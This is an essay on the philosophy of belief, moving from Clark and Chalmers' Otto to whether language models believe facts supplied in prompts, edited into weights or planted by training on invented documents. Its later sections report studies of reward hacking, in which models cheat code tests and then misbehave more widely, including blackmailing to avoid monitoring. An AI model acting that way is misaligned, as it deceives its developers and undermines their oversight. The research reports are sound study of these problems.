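In Clark and Chalmers's example, two people hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto (a different character from the Ottos in Stich's examples) has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook where he writes down what he learns and looks it up when needed. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

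Clark and Chalmers give a functionalist argument. If a state is a belief because of its causal role, it shouldn't matter whether the state is inside the skull, and Otto's notebook entry guides his walk just as Inga's memory guides hers. Someone could object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. They reply that this adds a needless step. Otto uses the notebook for nearly everything, so we would have to include it in explanations of nearly everything he does, yet nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inward, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and the only present difference that explains this is what is written in his notebook.

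The extra step of citing Otto's beliefs about his notebook is sometimes needed. If he checks his pocket before leaving home, we explain this by his belief that he needs the notebook, and Inga does nothing similar. But Clark and Chalmers are proposing a way to use the word "belief", not describing how people already use it. They say the notebook's contents should count as Otto's beliefs because his case resembles Inga's in every respect that matters for explaining action.

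### When an entry would count

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- When the notebook would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get the information from it without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief must have been endorsed in the past, since a person might acquire one through subliminal perception or tampering with her memory. The other features matter more. A tourist who consults a guidebook once has no standing belief in what it contains, and someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking his diary is a doubtful case. Occasional interruptions in access don't matter much, since Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep any more than Otto can read his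 notebook in the shower.

A slip of paper in a drawer could therefore be part of a belief, if a forgetful woman relied on it as Otto relies on his notebook. The believer would be the woman, or the woman together with the slip, but not the drawer, and she is the one who would endorse the sentence when she read it.

In a discussion on The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers said that he and Clark used "endorse" to mean roughly "occurrently believe". The four features therefore help us decide when a sentence nobody is thinking about counts as a belief, but only if we already know what it is to believe a sentence one is thinking about. Chalmers denied that the features were necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, someone may believe that kangaroos can't fly without ever having considered it, partly because it follows from other things she believes.

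### Entries that do not adjust

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries*, accepts the functionalist argument but thinks that the notebook lacks an important part of a belief's role, which Weiskopf calls informational integration. A change in some of a person's beliefs causes suitable changes in related ones, usually quickly and without effort. For example, if I learn that a married couple, Sam and Max, have divorced, I will probably stop believing that they share an address.

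He tests this on Waldo, whose memory fails only now and then. Waldo writes "The museum is on 53rd Street" in a notebook. Later he hears that the museum has been torn down to make way for a bypass, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also remembered that the museum café made good coffee, he would now think of that in the past tense. But the sentence in the notebook does not change. Otto's situation is worse, because he may have the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20, with nothing linking the two entries. If both entries are beliefs, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists.

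Weiskopf asks what we could predict from such an incoherent pair of beliefs. He adds that the problem gets worse as the notebook grows, since a larger notebook is more useful but makes it easier to forget what is already in it. If extended minds were as common as their defenders suppose, this kind of incoherence would be common too.

But people's memories also fail to adjust. David Lewis had conflicting beliefs about a street and a railway until he considered them together, and Cherniak's Smith held a match near a gasoline tank although he knew that flames ignite gasoline. Weiskopf grants that people are far from consistent, and that a fanatic may keep a belief whatever the evidence. He claims only that beliefs typically adjust to information the believer considers relevant, whereas notebook entries by default do not.

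The difference between Inga's memory and Otto's notebook may be smaller than it looks. On the simple model of memory that Cherniak used, a stored belief does nothing until someone recalls it. If Inga hears about the demolition, the old address may stay in her memory unchanged, but thinking of the museum also brings the news to mind, so she doesn't set off for 53rd Street. Otto could get much the same result by keeping everything about the museum on one page, where he would see both entries and cross one out. On this model, Inga's advantage is in how she retrieves information, and the sentences in her head may be as inert as those on paper.

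Weiskopf allows that the entries in Otto's notebook might be beliefs if Otto indexed the notebook and corrected it by hand, but he argues that hardly anyone goes to this trouble. He doesn't require the updating to be automatic or to use the brain's own method. He also describes Wanda, whose electronic memory is wired into her brain and adjusts along with everything else she remembers. Its contents would be much better candidates for beliefs.

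The objection is strongest against Waldo's entry. He will sincerely say that the museum is gone, and it would be odd to insist that he also believes it is on 53rd Street because of a page he has forgotten. The objection is weaker against an entry that doesn't contradict anything Otto has learned. Once Otto reads that entry, he can combine it with anything else he knows, which an ordinary speaker can't do with a stored rule of grammar.

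*The Write Kind of Memory* (Popple, 2026) argues that biological memory is reconstructive and helps to regulate what we accept, and that Otto's notebook does neither. These differences are real, but not all of them favour Inga's memory over the notebook as a store of beliefs. Reconstruction also produces false memories, and many people imagine their beliefs are kept in a kind of warehouse, which a notebook resembles more than a brain does.

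### Remembering a name without believing it

Automatic endorsement led to a different dispute on The Brains Blog. Kenneth Aizawa, a critic of the extended mind, describes a man called Dotto who never trusts or relies on the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always right. If endorsement were necessary for memory, Dotto would have no memory of these names, which Aizawa thinks is plainly wrong.

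Weiskopf answered that Dotto remembers the name but doesn't believe that it belongs to the person in front of him. A memory is an accessible trace of past information, and a person can have "all sorts of things sloshing around" in memory without believing them. Remembered information is a belief only if the person also accepts it when retrieving it.

Aizawa then varied the case by supposing that Dotto once trusted his memory for faces, but read a scientific article and wrongly concluded that such memories are unreliable. Reading the article doesn't change the names he has stored. Aizawa takes this to show that trust has nothing to do with memory. If Weiskopf is right about belief, it also shows that a person can lose many beliefs at once while everything stored stays the same.

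Aizawa also brought up blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see. A patient known as CLT heard two tones and had to say which one came with a flashing black circle. When the circle was on his right, he was correct more than 95 per cent of the time. When it was on his left, he insisted that he never saw anything, yet in one small area he still did better than chance. Aizawa suggests that CLT believed something he didn't endorse. Weiskopf replies that CLT was guessing, and that a person who guesses "heads" doesn't believe that the coin will land heads. Weiskopf seems right about CLT's attitude, although CLT's guesses drew on information about the circle, unlike guesses about a coin toss.

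### A database that draws conclusions

Otto has to supply every inference himself. Some computer systems store sentences and draw conclusions from them. A symbolic knowledge base is a collection of statements in a fixed notation, and an inference program applies rules to them. A zoo might have this one, written here in English:

Suppose a database stores the sentences "Zara is a giraffe" and "Zara is in the north paddock", along with the rule "If x is a giraffe and x is in y, then y needs a high feeder." A program can apply the rule to the two sentences and derive "The north paddock needs a high feeder."

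The program searches for a statement of the form "x is a giraffe", finds the one about Zara, and replaces x with "Zara" throughout the rule. It then searches for "Zara is in y", replaces y with "the north paddock", and adds the conclusion. Nobody typed in that conclusion, and if a keeper had deleted either stored statement, the program would not have reached it. This makes the program quite unlike Block's machine, which only looked up what programmers had already worked out.

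The program clearly has one of the four causal links in the functionalist's account, the link from inference. It has a weak version of the link to assertion, because it prints the conclusion when a keeper asks. It lacks the link from perception, since if Zara wanders into another paddock, the stored statements stay the same until somebody types in the change. It also lacks the link to action, because it has no desire to feed giraffes and no feeder goes up unless a keeper reads the result.

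The program does well on Stich's criterion. Given the rule "If Zara is in the north paddock, Chomsky is mistaken", it will derive that Chomsky is mistaken, just as Stich's linguist would. So a sentence's readiness to combine with others can't be enough to make it a belief. Stich used this criterion to separate beliefs from other states within people, who already perceive, want things and act.

Weiskopf's test gives a mixed result. Suppose Zara moves and a keeper replaces "north" with "south". If the program recomputes its conclusions each time, the old conclusion about the feeder disappears. But if it saved that conclusion, the sentence will remain, like Otto's page 10, unless the program also recorded which statements it came from. If the keeper adds the new location without deleting the old one, the program will derive that both paddocks need high feeders. It will not detect a conflict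 unless a programmer has supplied a rule that no animal is in two places at once. According to Weiskopf, building systems that spread changes sensibly is a major challenge for artificial intelligence.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a reasoning program with the links the zoo's program lacks. It would take in observations from a camera, store sentences about them, draw inferences, and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) hoped that a good definition of belief would count the program's stored sentences as its beliefs. He said it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set of beliefs fitted the program as well or better.

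His definition doesn't require stored sentences, however. It sets standards for judging any proposal about what a machine believes. The proposed beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, change reasonably as new information comes in, and be as consistent as possible. They should also help explain the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. If two proposals explain equally much, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone should be assigned no beliefs.

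McCarthy says that even a thermostat can have beliefs by these standards. It can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, but he ascribes to it no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he makes the claim partly to provoke, but he thinks the simple case shows clearly what ascribing beliefs to more complex systems involves. If a computer shared by many users won't run someone's program, it may help an engineer to ask whether the system "believes" that this person has used up his allowance. She can often test this without knowing much about how the system works.

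John Searle gave the best-known reply to claims of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that running a program can't be enough for intentionality, the feature that makes a mental state about something, because a person could carry out the same program without it. Someone could run the zoo's program by matching the patterns and writing out the last line in a notation she had never learned, with no idea that it concerned a giraffe. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's later recollection that he once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and got the three beliefs in reply. Searle admired McCarthy's courage but called this his favourite example of exaggerated claims about computers.

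McCarthy had already conceded part of this. He wrote that we need not say the thermostat understood the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of that sentence belonged to our language, not the thermostat's. So the two men differ over whether a state can be a belief when its owner doesn't understand what it says. Most people who heard about Mrs. T thought it could not. By that standard the thermostat has no beliefs, though it may be useful to speak as if it did. The reply is less decisive against the program McCarthy planned, because a functionalist can say that the program's camera and actions would connect its sentences to the things they describe. Searle would answer that a believer needs the causal powers of a brain.

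### Text given to a language model

A language model can answer from its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input, and from text supplied with the question. Users or the software around the model may supply a document in the prompt, a page returned by a search, or a memory file of notes from earlier conversations. Supplying text leaves the weights unchanged, unlike editing a fact into them.

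Set beside the features that Clark and Chalmers list, these kinds of text differ quite a lot:

| Text | Consulted whenever relevant? | Accepted on reading? | There because the reader accepted it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document in a prompt | Only in that conversation | Not always | No |
| Search result | Only if the model searches | Not always | No |
| Memory file | Yes, if the software always loads it | Not always | Perhaps, if the model wrote it |

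A search result is much like the tourist's guidebook. A memory file comes closest to Otto's notebook, if the model has something like acceptance.

Acceptance matters most when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. Suppose a model that would normally put the Museum of Modern Art on 53rd Street is given a passage that puts it on 51st. It may repeat the passage, keep to its usual answer, or point out the discrepancy. A simple test is to ask many such questions with and without an altered passage and count how often the answer changes. But a changed answer is weak evidence of belief, because anyone taking a reading test would answer "51st Street" if asked what the passage said, whatever she thought herself. A more informative test would be to ask for a walking route or a nearby restaurant, without mentioning the passage, and see whether those answers also fitted 51st Street.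 An experimenter could then add that the passage came from a novel. If the model went back to 53rd Street, it would be like Dotto after he read the article, with the sentence still easy to retrieve but no longer guiding the answers.

Whether a passage that guides the model's answers counts as a belief depends on the account of belief. A defender of inner sentences will treat the characters in the prompt like ink on paper and ask whether processing them produces an inner representation that the model uses as a premise. A functionalist can say that the supplied sentence plays part of a belief's role during the conversation, because it affects what the model infers and asserts and, if the model can book a taxi, what it does. A holist will ask about neighbouring beliefs. If the model has any beliefs, it has plenty about streets and museums, so the supplied sentence is no more isolated than the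 orphan's new sentence about a brother in Cleveland.

Weiskopf's requirement counts against a memory file that stays the same after the user makes a correction, because the next conversation will begin with the old address. A file that software revised after every correction would come closer to meeting the requirement, and would be a little like Wanda's device. Within one conversation, the model also has an advantage over Otto, who reads one page at a time. The text it processes for its next answer can include both an old statement and its correction, so the model could reconcile them.

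A dispositionalist would look at the model's whole pattern of dispositions. If the model says "51st Street" when asked but plans a route to 53rd, it only partly fits the stereotype, as Geraldine did. On Schwitzgebel's version, it also matters whether the model has any conscious experience. Dennett and McCarthy would ask whether it helps to say that the model thinks the museum is on 51st Street. It may help an engineer a good deal in finding out why the model keeps sending visitors to the wrong place, because it suggests checking the memory file for a false statement before looking for a fault in the route planner.

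## Facts written into language models

Adding a passage to a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but engineers can also change the weights. This is something like the operation Dennett imagined, in which a surgeon alters a patient's brain to try to make the patient believe in a nonexistent brother in Cleveland. Engineers can then test what else the change affected.

### How a model holds a fact

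A language model divides text into words and parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through dozens of layers, which combine them and multiply them by large tables of weights. The model then gives each possible next word a probability. During training, a program repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to make the words that actually come next in the training text more probable. A model that reliably continues "The Museum of Modern Art is in" with "New York" must have information about the museum somewhere in its weights.

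No line in a language model's tables of weights reads "the museum is in New York", and a single weight may help to process text on many subjects. An engineer therefore can't add a fact by typing in a sentence, as a keeper can with the zoo's database. Unlike Dennett's surgeon, who knows the brain's code, engineers don't know the code of the weights, if there is one. They mostly find out whether an edit worked by asking the model questions.

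Researchers have some idea of where in a model to make these edits. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a model that matter when it recalls a fact. They scrambled the model's input for the subject of a sentence, such as the museum's name, then restored the normal activity of one part at a time to see when the right answer came back. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), these tests pointed to the feed-forward modules in the early and middle layers, which process the vector for each word separately.

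### Editing the weights directly

The method that Meng and colleagues built on this finding, rank-one model editing, treats a table of weights as a memory that pairs keys with values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains the idea and applies it to another kind of model. The key is the vector that reaches the table when the model has read the subject's name. The value is the vector that comes out, which steers the model towards a completion. To move the museum to Seattle, an engineer has a program search for a value v that would make the model answer "Seattle". She then changes the table W so that the museum's key k produces v:

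> W<sub>new</sub> = W + (v − Wk)u<sup>T</sup> / (u · k)

Wk is the old value, so v − Wk is the correction for the museum. The vector u determines how much of this correction applies to other inputs. For an input x, the fraction is (u · x)/(u · k), which is 1 for the museum's own key k. The simplest choice for u is k itself. Meng and colleagues adjust u for how keys vary together in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts less.

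Vectors in a real model have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the output (1, 0) means New York and (0, 1) means Seattle. The table W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. The museum's key is (1, 0), and the correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). With u = k, the edit changes the rows of W to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Subject | Key | Value before | Share of correction | Value after |
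|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum of Modern Art | (1, 0) | (1, 0): New York | 1 | (0, 1): Seattle |
| Space Needle | (0, 1) | (0, 1): Seattle | 0 | (0, 1): Seattle |
| Guggenheim Museum | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6): mostly New York | 0.8 | (0, 1.4): Seattle |

The edit has also changed the Guggenheim's stored location, because its key resembles the other museum's. Such side effects are easier to avoid with thousands of dimensions and a better choice of u. But the formula still spreads the change by similarity between keys and doesn't compute what follows from the new fact, such as the edited museum being in a different time zone.

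The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Training on invented documents

The other method is called synthetic document finetuning. An engineer describes a world in which the false fact is true, and a language model turns the description into thousands of documents that take the fact for granted. The engineer then trains the target model on these documents in the usual way, by making their words more probable. Rowan Wang and others described the method on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in April 2025.

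Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used generated documents to plant claims in language models, including the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the texts. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 20 million tokens, for about $80. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each invented document. Without these steps, the trained model mentioned the planted claim too often when asked about other things.

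Dennett's surgeon writes in one sentence and does nothing to add related ones. The training documents are based on a description that includes background, supporting reasons and likely consequences, so training on them supplies many of the related sentences, as Dennett thought a successful surgeon would have to. Variety among the documents also seems to matter. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences.

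### The criteria as tests

Most of the philosophical criteria have a counterpart that engineers can test. Suppose that someone has planted the claim that the Museum of Modern Art is in Seattle:

| Test | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Where would I fly to see MoMA?" | That the fact isn't tied to one string of words, like a parrot's phrase |
| Consequences | "When it's noon in Chicago, what time is it at the museum?" | Inferential integration |
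| Reversal | "Which famous art museum is in Seattle?" | Access from the other end, which the phone-book man lacked |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? My guidebook says New York." | Whether the fact survives reflection, as Dennett requires |
| Other tasks | "Plan a weekend in Seattle for a painter." | The link from belief to action |
| Probe | A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity | Whether the model represents the statement as it represents true ones |

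The easiest test for an edited model to pass is answering reworded questions about the new fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) describes a standard set of questions for judging edits, with human-written paraphrases of each. Passing such a test is weak evidence of belief, since Mrs. T could probably have answered several versions of the question about McKinley.

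### Missing consequences and one-way facts

Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a set of questions that test whether editing one fact also changes the related facts that should change with it. The leading editing methods often failed to produce these further changes. The questions covered only a small fraction of the possible consequences and went no further than two steps from the edit. A model that moves the museum to Seattle but leaves it in New York's time zone is much like the patient who says she has a brother and also says she is an only child. The problem persisted beyond the methods of 2023, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses it again.

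Ordinary training can also teach a model a fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the team trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description fitted only one person. Given the description, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

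This failure is more severe than the phone-book man's, because he could find the name that goes with a number by reading through his entries, and the model has no such list. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks the fact altogether, since it can still supply the description when given the name. On Elga and Rayo's approach, the information is available to the model for the purpose of supplying the description but not for supplying the name.

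Later work suggests that the failure comes largely from how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama zero, but a different way of finetuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that training on more text doesn't remove the problem, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. They addressed it by training on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact. A newer model may therefore do well on reversal because its training text contained the fact in both directions, rather than because it worked out one from the other.

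### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues put most of these tests together in 2025. They measured what they called belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one that a model learned in its original training. They looked at whether the model used the fact in other contexts, whether it kept to the fact under pressure, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and usually planted one fact at a time. The 24 facts fell into four groups:

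| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the data ends | 5 | A failed uprising left Assad in power in December 2024 |

They compared document training with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a successor to rank-one editing that limits its changes so as to protect the facts in 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Because an edit can hold only a short statement, they broke each description into single-sentence claims and planted those.

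To test the cake claim, the researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They used another language model to classify each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and excluded those it classified as ambiguous. Prompted models and document-trained models generally used the false fact. Edited models mostly did not, and making more edits for each claim didn't reliably change this. Document training sometimes affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

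Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up the planted fact, while the document-trained models were more likely to defend it. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that supported the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. When asked to check its answer about Kansas, one prompted model said that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59 per cent against. A document-trained model defended the false result and added details about turnout in rural counties. Its response is rather like that of Dennett's patient, who invents a taxi driver called Alfonso, except that some of the model's details came from its training documents.

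More time to think made little difference. Slocum and colleagues gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens to question six planted facts. It changed its position in at most 10 per cent of cases, and not always towards the truth. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned the commonly advised 350°F but still settled on 450°F. This could be a sign of firm belief, but Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may never have taught these models to question what they recall.

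The researchers trained a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on 200 ordinary true and false statements. When applied to the planted facts, it usually classified the planted statement as true and the statement it replaced as false, except when the planted fact was egregious. This held for both prompting and document training. Since the prompted models abandoned the planted facts so easily under pressure, a probe's classification of a statement as true can't be enough to establish a stable belief.

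Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe to look for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in a smaller model, and the probe picked out most of the false ones. Among the events planted by training on documents, it missed all those dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. The differences it detected don't establish disbelief, because the invented documents contained unusually many words like "surprising" and the probe may have picked up on traces of these.

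### Which facts failed to take hold

Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the hardest to plant. The model with the false law of gravity used the inverse cube when it solved physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This resembles Geraldine's state of mind about her son more than a simple failure to believe. The probability that the model gave the false answer before training accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts on most measures. The more plausible facts usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while the egregious ones kept benefiting from more. One egregious fact, a supposed habit among programmers of writing "ignore below" in their code, scored 80 per cent on direct questions when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent when they repeated 2,000 documents instead.

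Labelling the documents as false had surprisingly little effect. A notice at the start of some documents, saying they had been inserted to make models believe something false, reduced the effect of training only for the egregious facts, although the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Gilbert's interrupted participants also remembered sentences labelled "false" as true, but nothing comparable to that interruption happens to a model in training.

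An instruction to pretend was much better than a label at keeping the model from believing false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by listing the false facts and telling it to answer as if they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. Training with the instruction conveyed much the same content as training without it, but the model learned that content more like an actor's lines than like a belief. This is probably the study's most interesting result for anyone who thinks that a stored content needs a further attitude to count as a belief.

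### Do the neighbours move?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online forum post, used probes to test the surrounding beliefs separately. Its author trained two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on documents about three false facts. A probe then estimated how far each model treated the planted claim and 20 related statements as true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average changes.

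| Planted fact | Claim, smaller model | Related statements | Claim, larger model | Related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the larger model, the rating of the cake claim changed a lot but the ratings of related statements hardly changed, as you would expect if the claim were stored as an isolated sentence. For the arithmetic claim, the ratings of some related statements changed as well. In the smaller model, all three changes spread to related statements, but the ratings of unrelated statements also changed, so some of that spread may have been indiscriminate. The related statements were sometimes only loosely related to the claim. Someone could easily accept that astronomers had found a dwarf planet and doubt that schools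 had updated their science curricula because of it.

Training on false documents also narrowed the gap between the larger model's average ratings of plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. If such training makes a model worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones in general, that may partly explain why it continues to affirm a planted fact.

Results from 2026 support parts of the earlier study. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each on documents about one false fact. Their main question was whether a single model could learn to accept any fact from a marked place in its prompt. It could to some extent, but the 25 document-trained models were better at maintaining their facts when users challenged them. Sutradhar and Roger also translated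 the models' internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". A document-trained model showed few of these terms for its own planted fact but did show them for false facts it hadn't trained on, so the training hadn't made it accept false facts in general. The training did, however, make the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude when it was asked about these subjects directly, but not its behaviour in other tasks. This seems to conflict with Slocum's results on code and budgets. The choice of subjects may explain the difference, since a baking temperature has an obvious place in the code for an oven, but it is less clear what a model that disapproved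 of the gig economy should do differently.

### Planted facts and later learning

People's beliefs also affect what they learn from new experiences. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether planted beliefs do the same. They started from the known problem that a model rewarded for passing tests on its code may learn to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test runs. Models that learn this sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as using blackmail to avoid monitoring. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting can prevent the wider misbehaviour.

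Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from the 2025 study. Its answers favoured cheating, applied that view in related contexts and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models trained without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models (p = 0.008).

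The same method worked when the link was new. A model trained on documents that described cheating models as judging actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add an association but has trouble overriding an old one, and that the usual tests can miss the difference. They used one model and one set of coding problems, and they say more or better documents might have overridden the old association.

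The result is a serious warning about the tests, but it doesn't quite show that the model failed to believe the documents. A person can be convinced that flying is safe and still grip the armrest, because an old association has outlasted her change of mind. A dispositionalist would say she only partly fits the stereotype for the belief, and would probably say the same of this model.

### Limits of the comparison with surgery

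Direct editing is the method most like what Dennett's surgeon does. Its typical result is also the most like the isolated sentence, since the model repeats the new fact while much of what it says on the subject stays the same. But the edit may be too crude to test whether a single belief is possible. The orphan's new sentence could combine with his other beliefs, whereas editing one table changes the response to a certain key and may not produce anything the rest of the model can combine with other facts.

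Training on documents produces something much more like a belief connected to related beliefs, but the experimenter supplies many of those related beliefs. If a model says that commercial bakeries need strict rules about burns, it may have inferred this from the oven temperature or read it in one of the 40,000 documents. The budget estimates are better evidence of inference because they are several steps removed from the oven temperature. A stronger test would be to remove every document that mentions a particular consequence and check whether the model still infers it.

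It is also harder to tell whether a model's answer reflects a belief. The answer Dennett's patient gives can be checked against her one life story, while a model can answer as many different characters. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a planted belief may be part of a role or appear only in some contexts, and that checking it involves the same difficulties as checking any other belief a model might have. The failed attempt to train a model to pretend counts against the simplest version of this worry, but a model could take on a role without being instructed to.

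The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the best ones of 2026. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to GPT-4.1, held planted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, but a model that was better at checking its own opinions might reject more planted facts. Belief depth measures how a planted fact compares with facts the model learned in its original training. If a planted fact passed every test, the model would hold it in much the same way as those facts. So if the model doesn't believe that Paris is in France, it doesn't believe the planted claim that cakes bake at 450°F either.

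## Whether language models' internal states meet the criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside a model to find out whether it believes even the facts it learned in its original training. Bets are a good guide to what people believe. If someone would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read all of a model's internal activity, alter part of it and run the model again, which nobody can do with a person.

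Herrmann and Levinstein hope to find an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. Such a mechanism would resemble the belief box but wouldn't require inner sentences. They grant that many accounts of belief don't need one. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

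### Four requirements

The first requirement, accuracy, is that what researchers read from the model should mostly be right, at least where the model ought to have true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true ones would help explain why it performs so well. The test has to use simple, settled matters, just as someone learning a stranger's language starts with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy. But settled facts tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online or accepted by most Westerners, and a probe could get a perfect score by detecting one of these instead of truth.

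Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Otherwise we couldn't say how the model takes the world to be. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, what is true in a novel may also be coherent, so a probe that detected truth in *The Lord of the Rings* could pass.

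A representation is uniform if the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity among their criteria mainly because it would let us apply a probe to questions whose answers we don't know. They allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, and in some sense have beliefs, without having a single representation of truth. Uniformity alone is weak evidence of belief, since a probe could detect sentence length equally well on every subject.

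The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella into the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. If it recommends the newspaper after researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, that is evidence that the representation guided its advice. But use is not sufficient for belief, since models also use a representation of whether a noun is plural to choose between "is" and "are", and nobody would call that a belief about the world. Use is also hard to test without knowing the model's goal, because true beliefs would help it both to inform people and to deceive them.

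### A statement and its negation

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "giraffes are mammals" and 0.8 to "giraffes are not mammals". If these were coherent degrees of belief, they would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.7.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) explains what is wrong with such numbers, using an argument that James Joyce published in 1998. A true statement has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. The error is the sum of the squared distances between each number and the correct value. The table compares the probe's numbers with a pair that adds up to 1.

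| Numbers for the statement and its negation | Error if giraffes are mammals | Error if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65 | 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85 |
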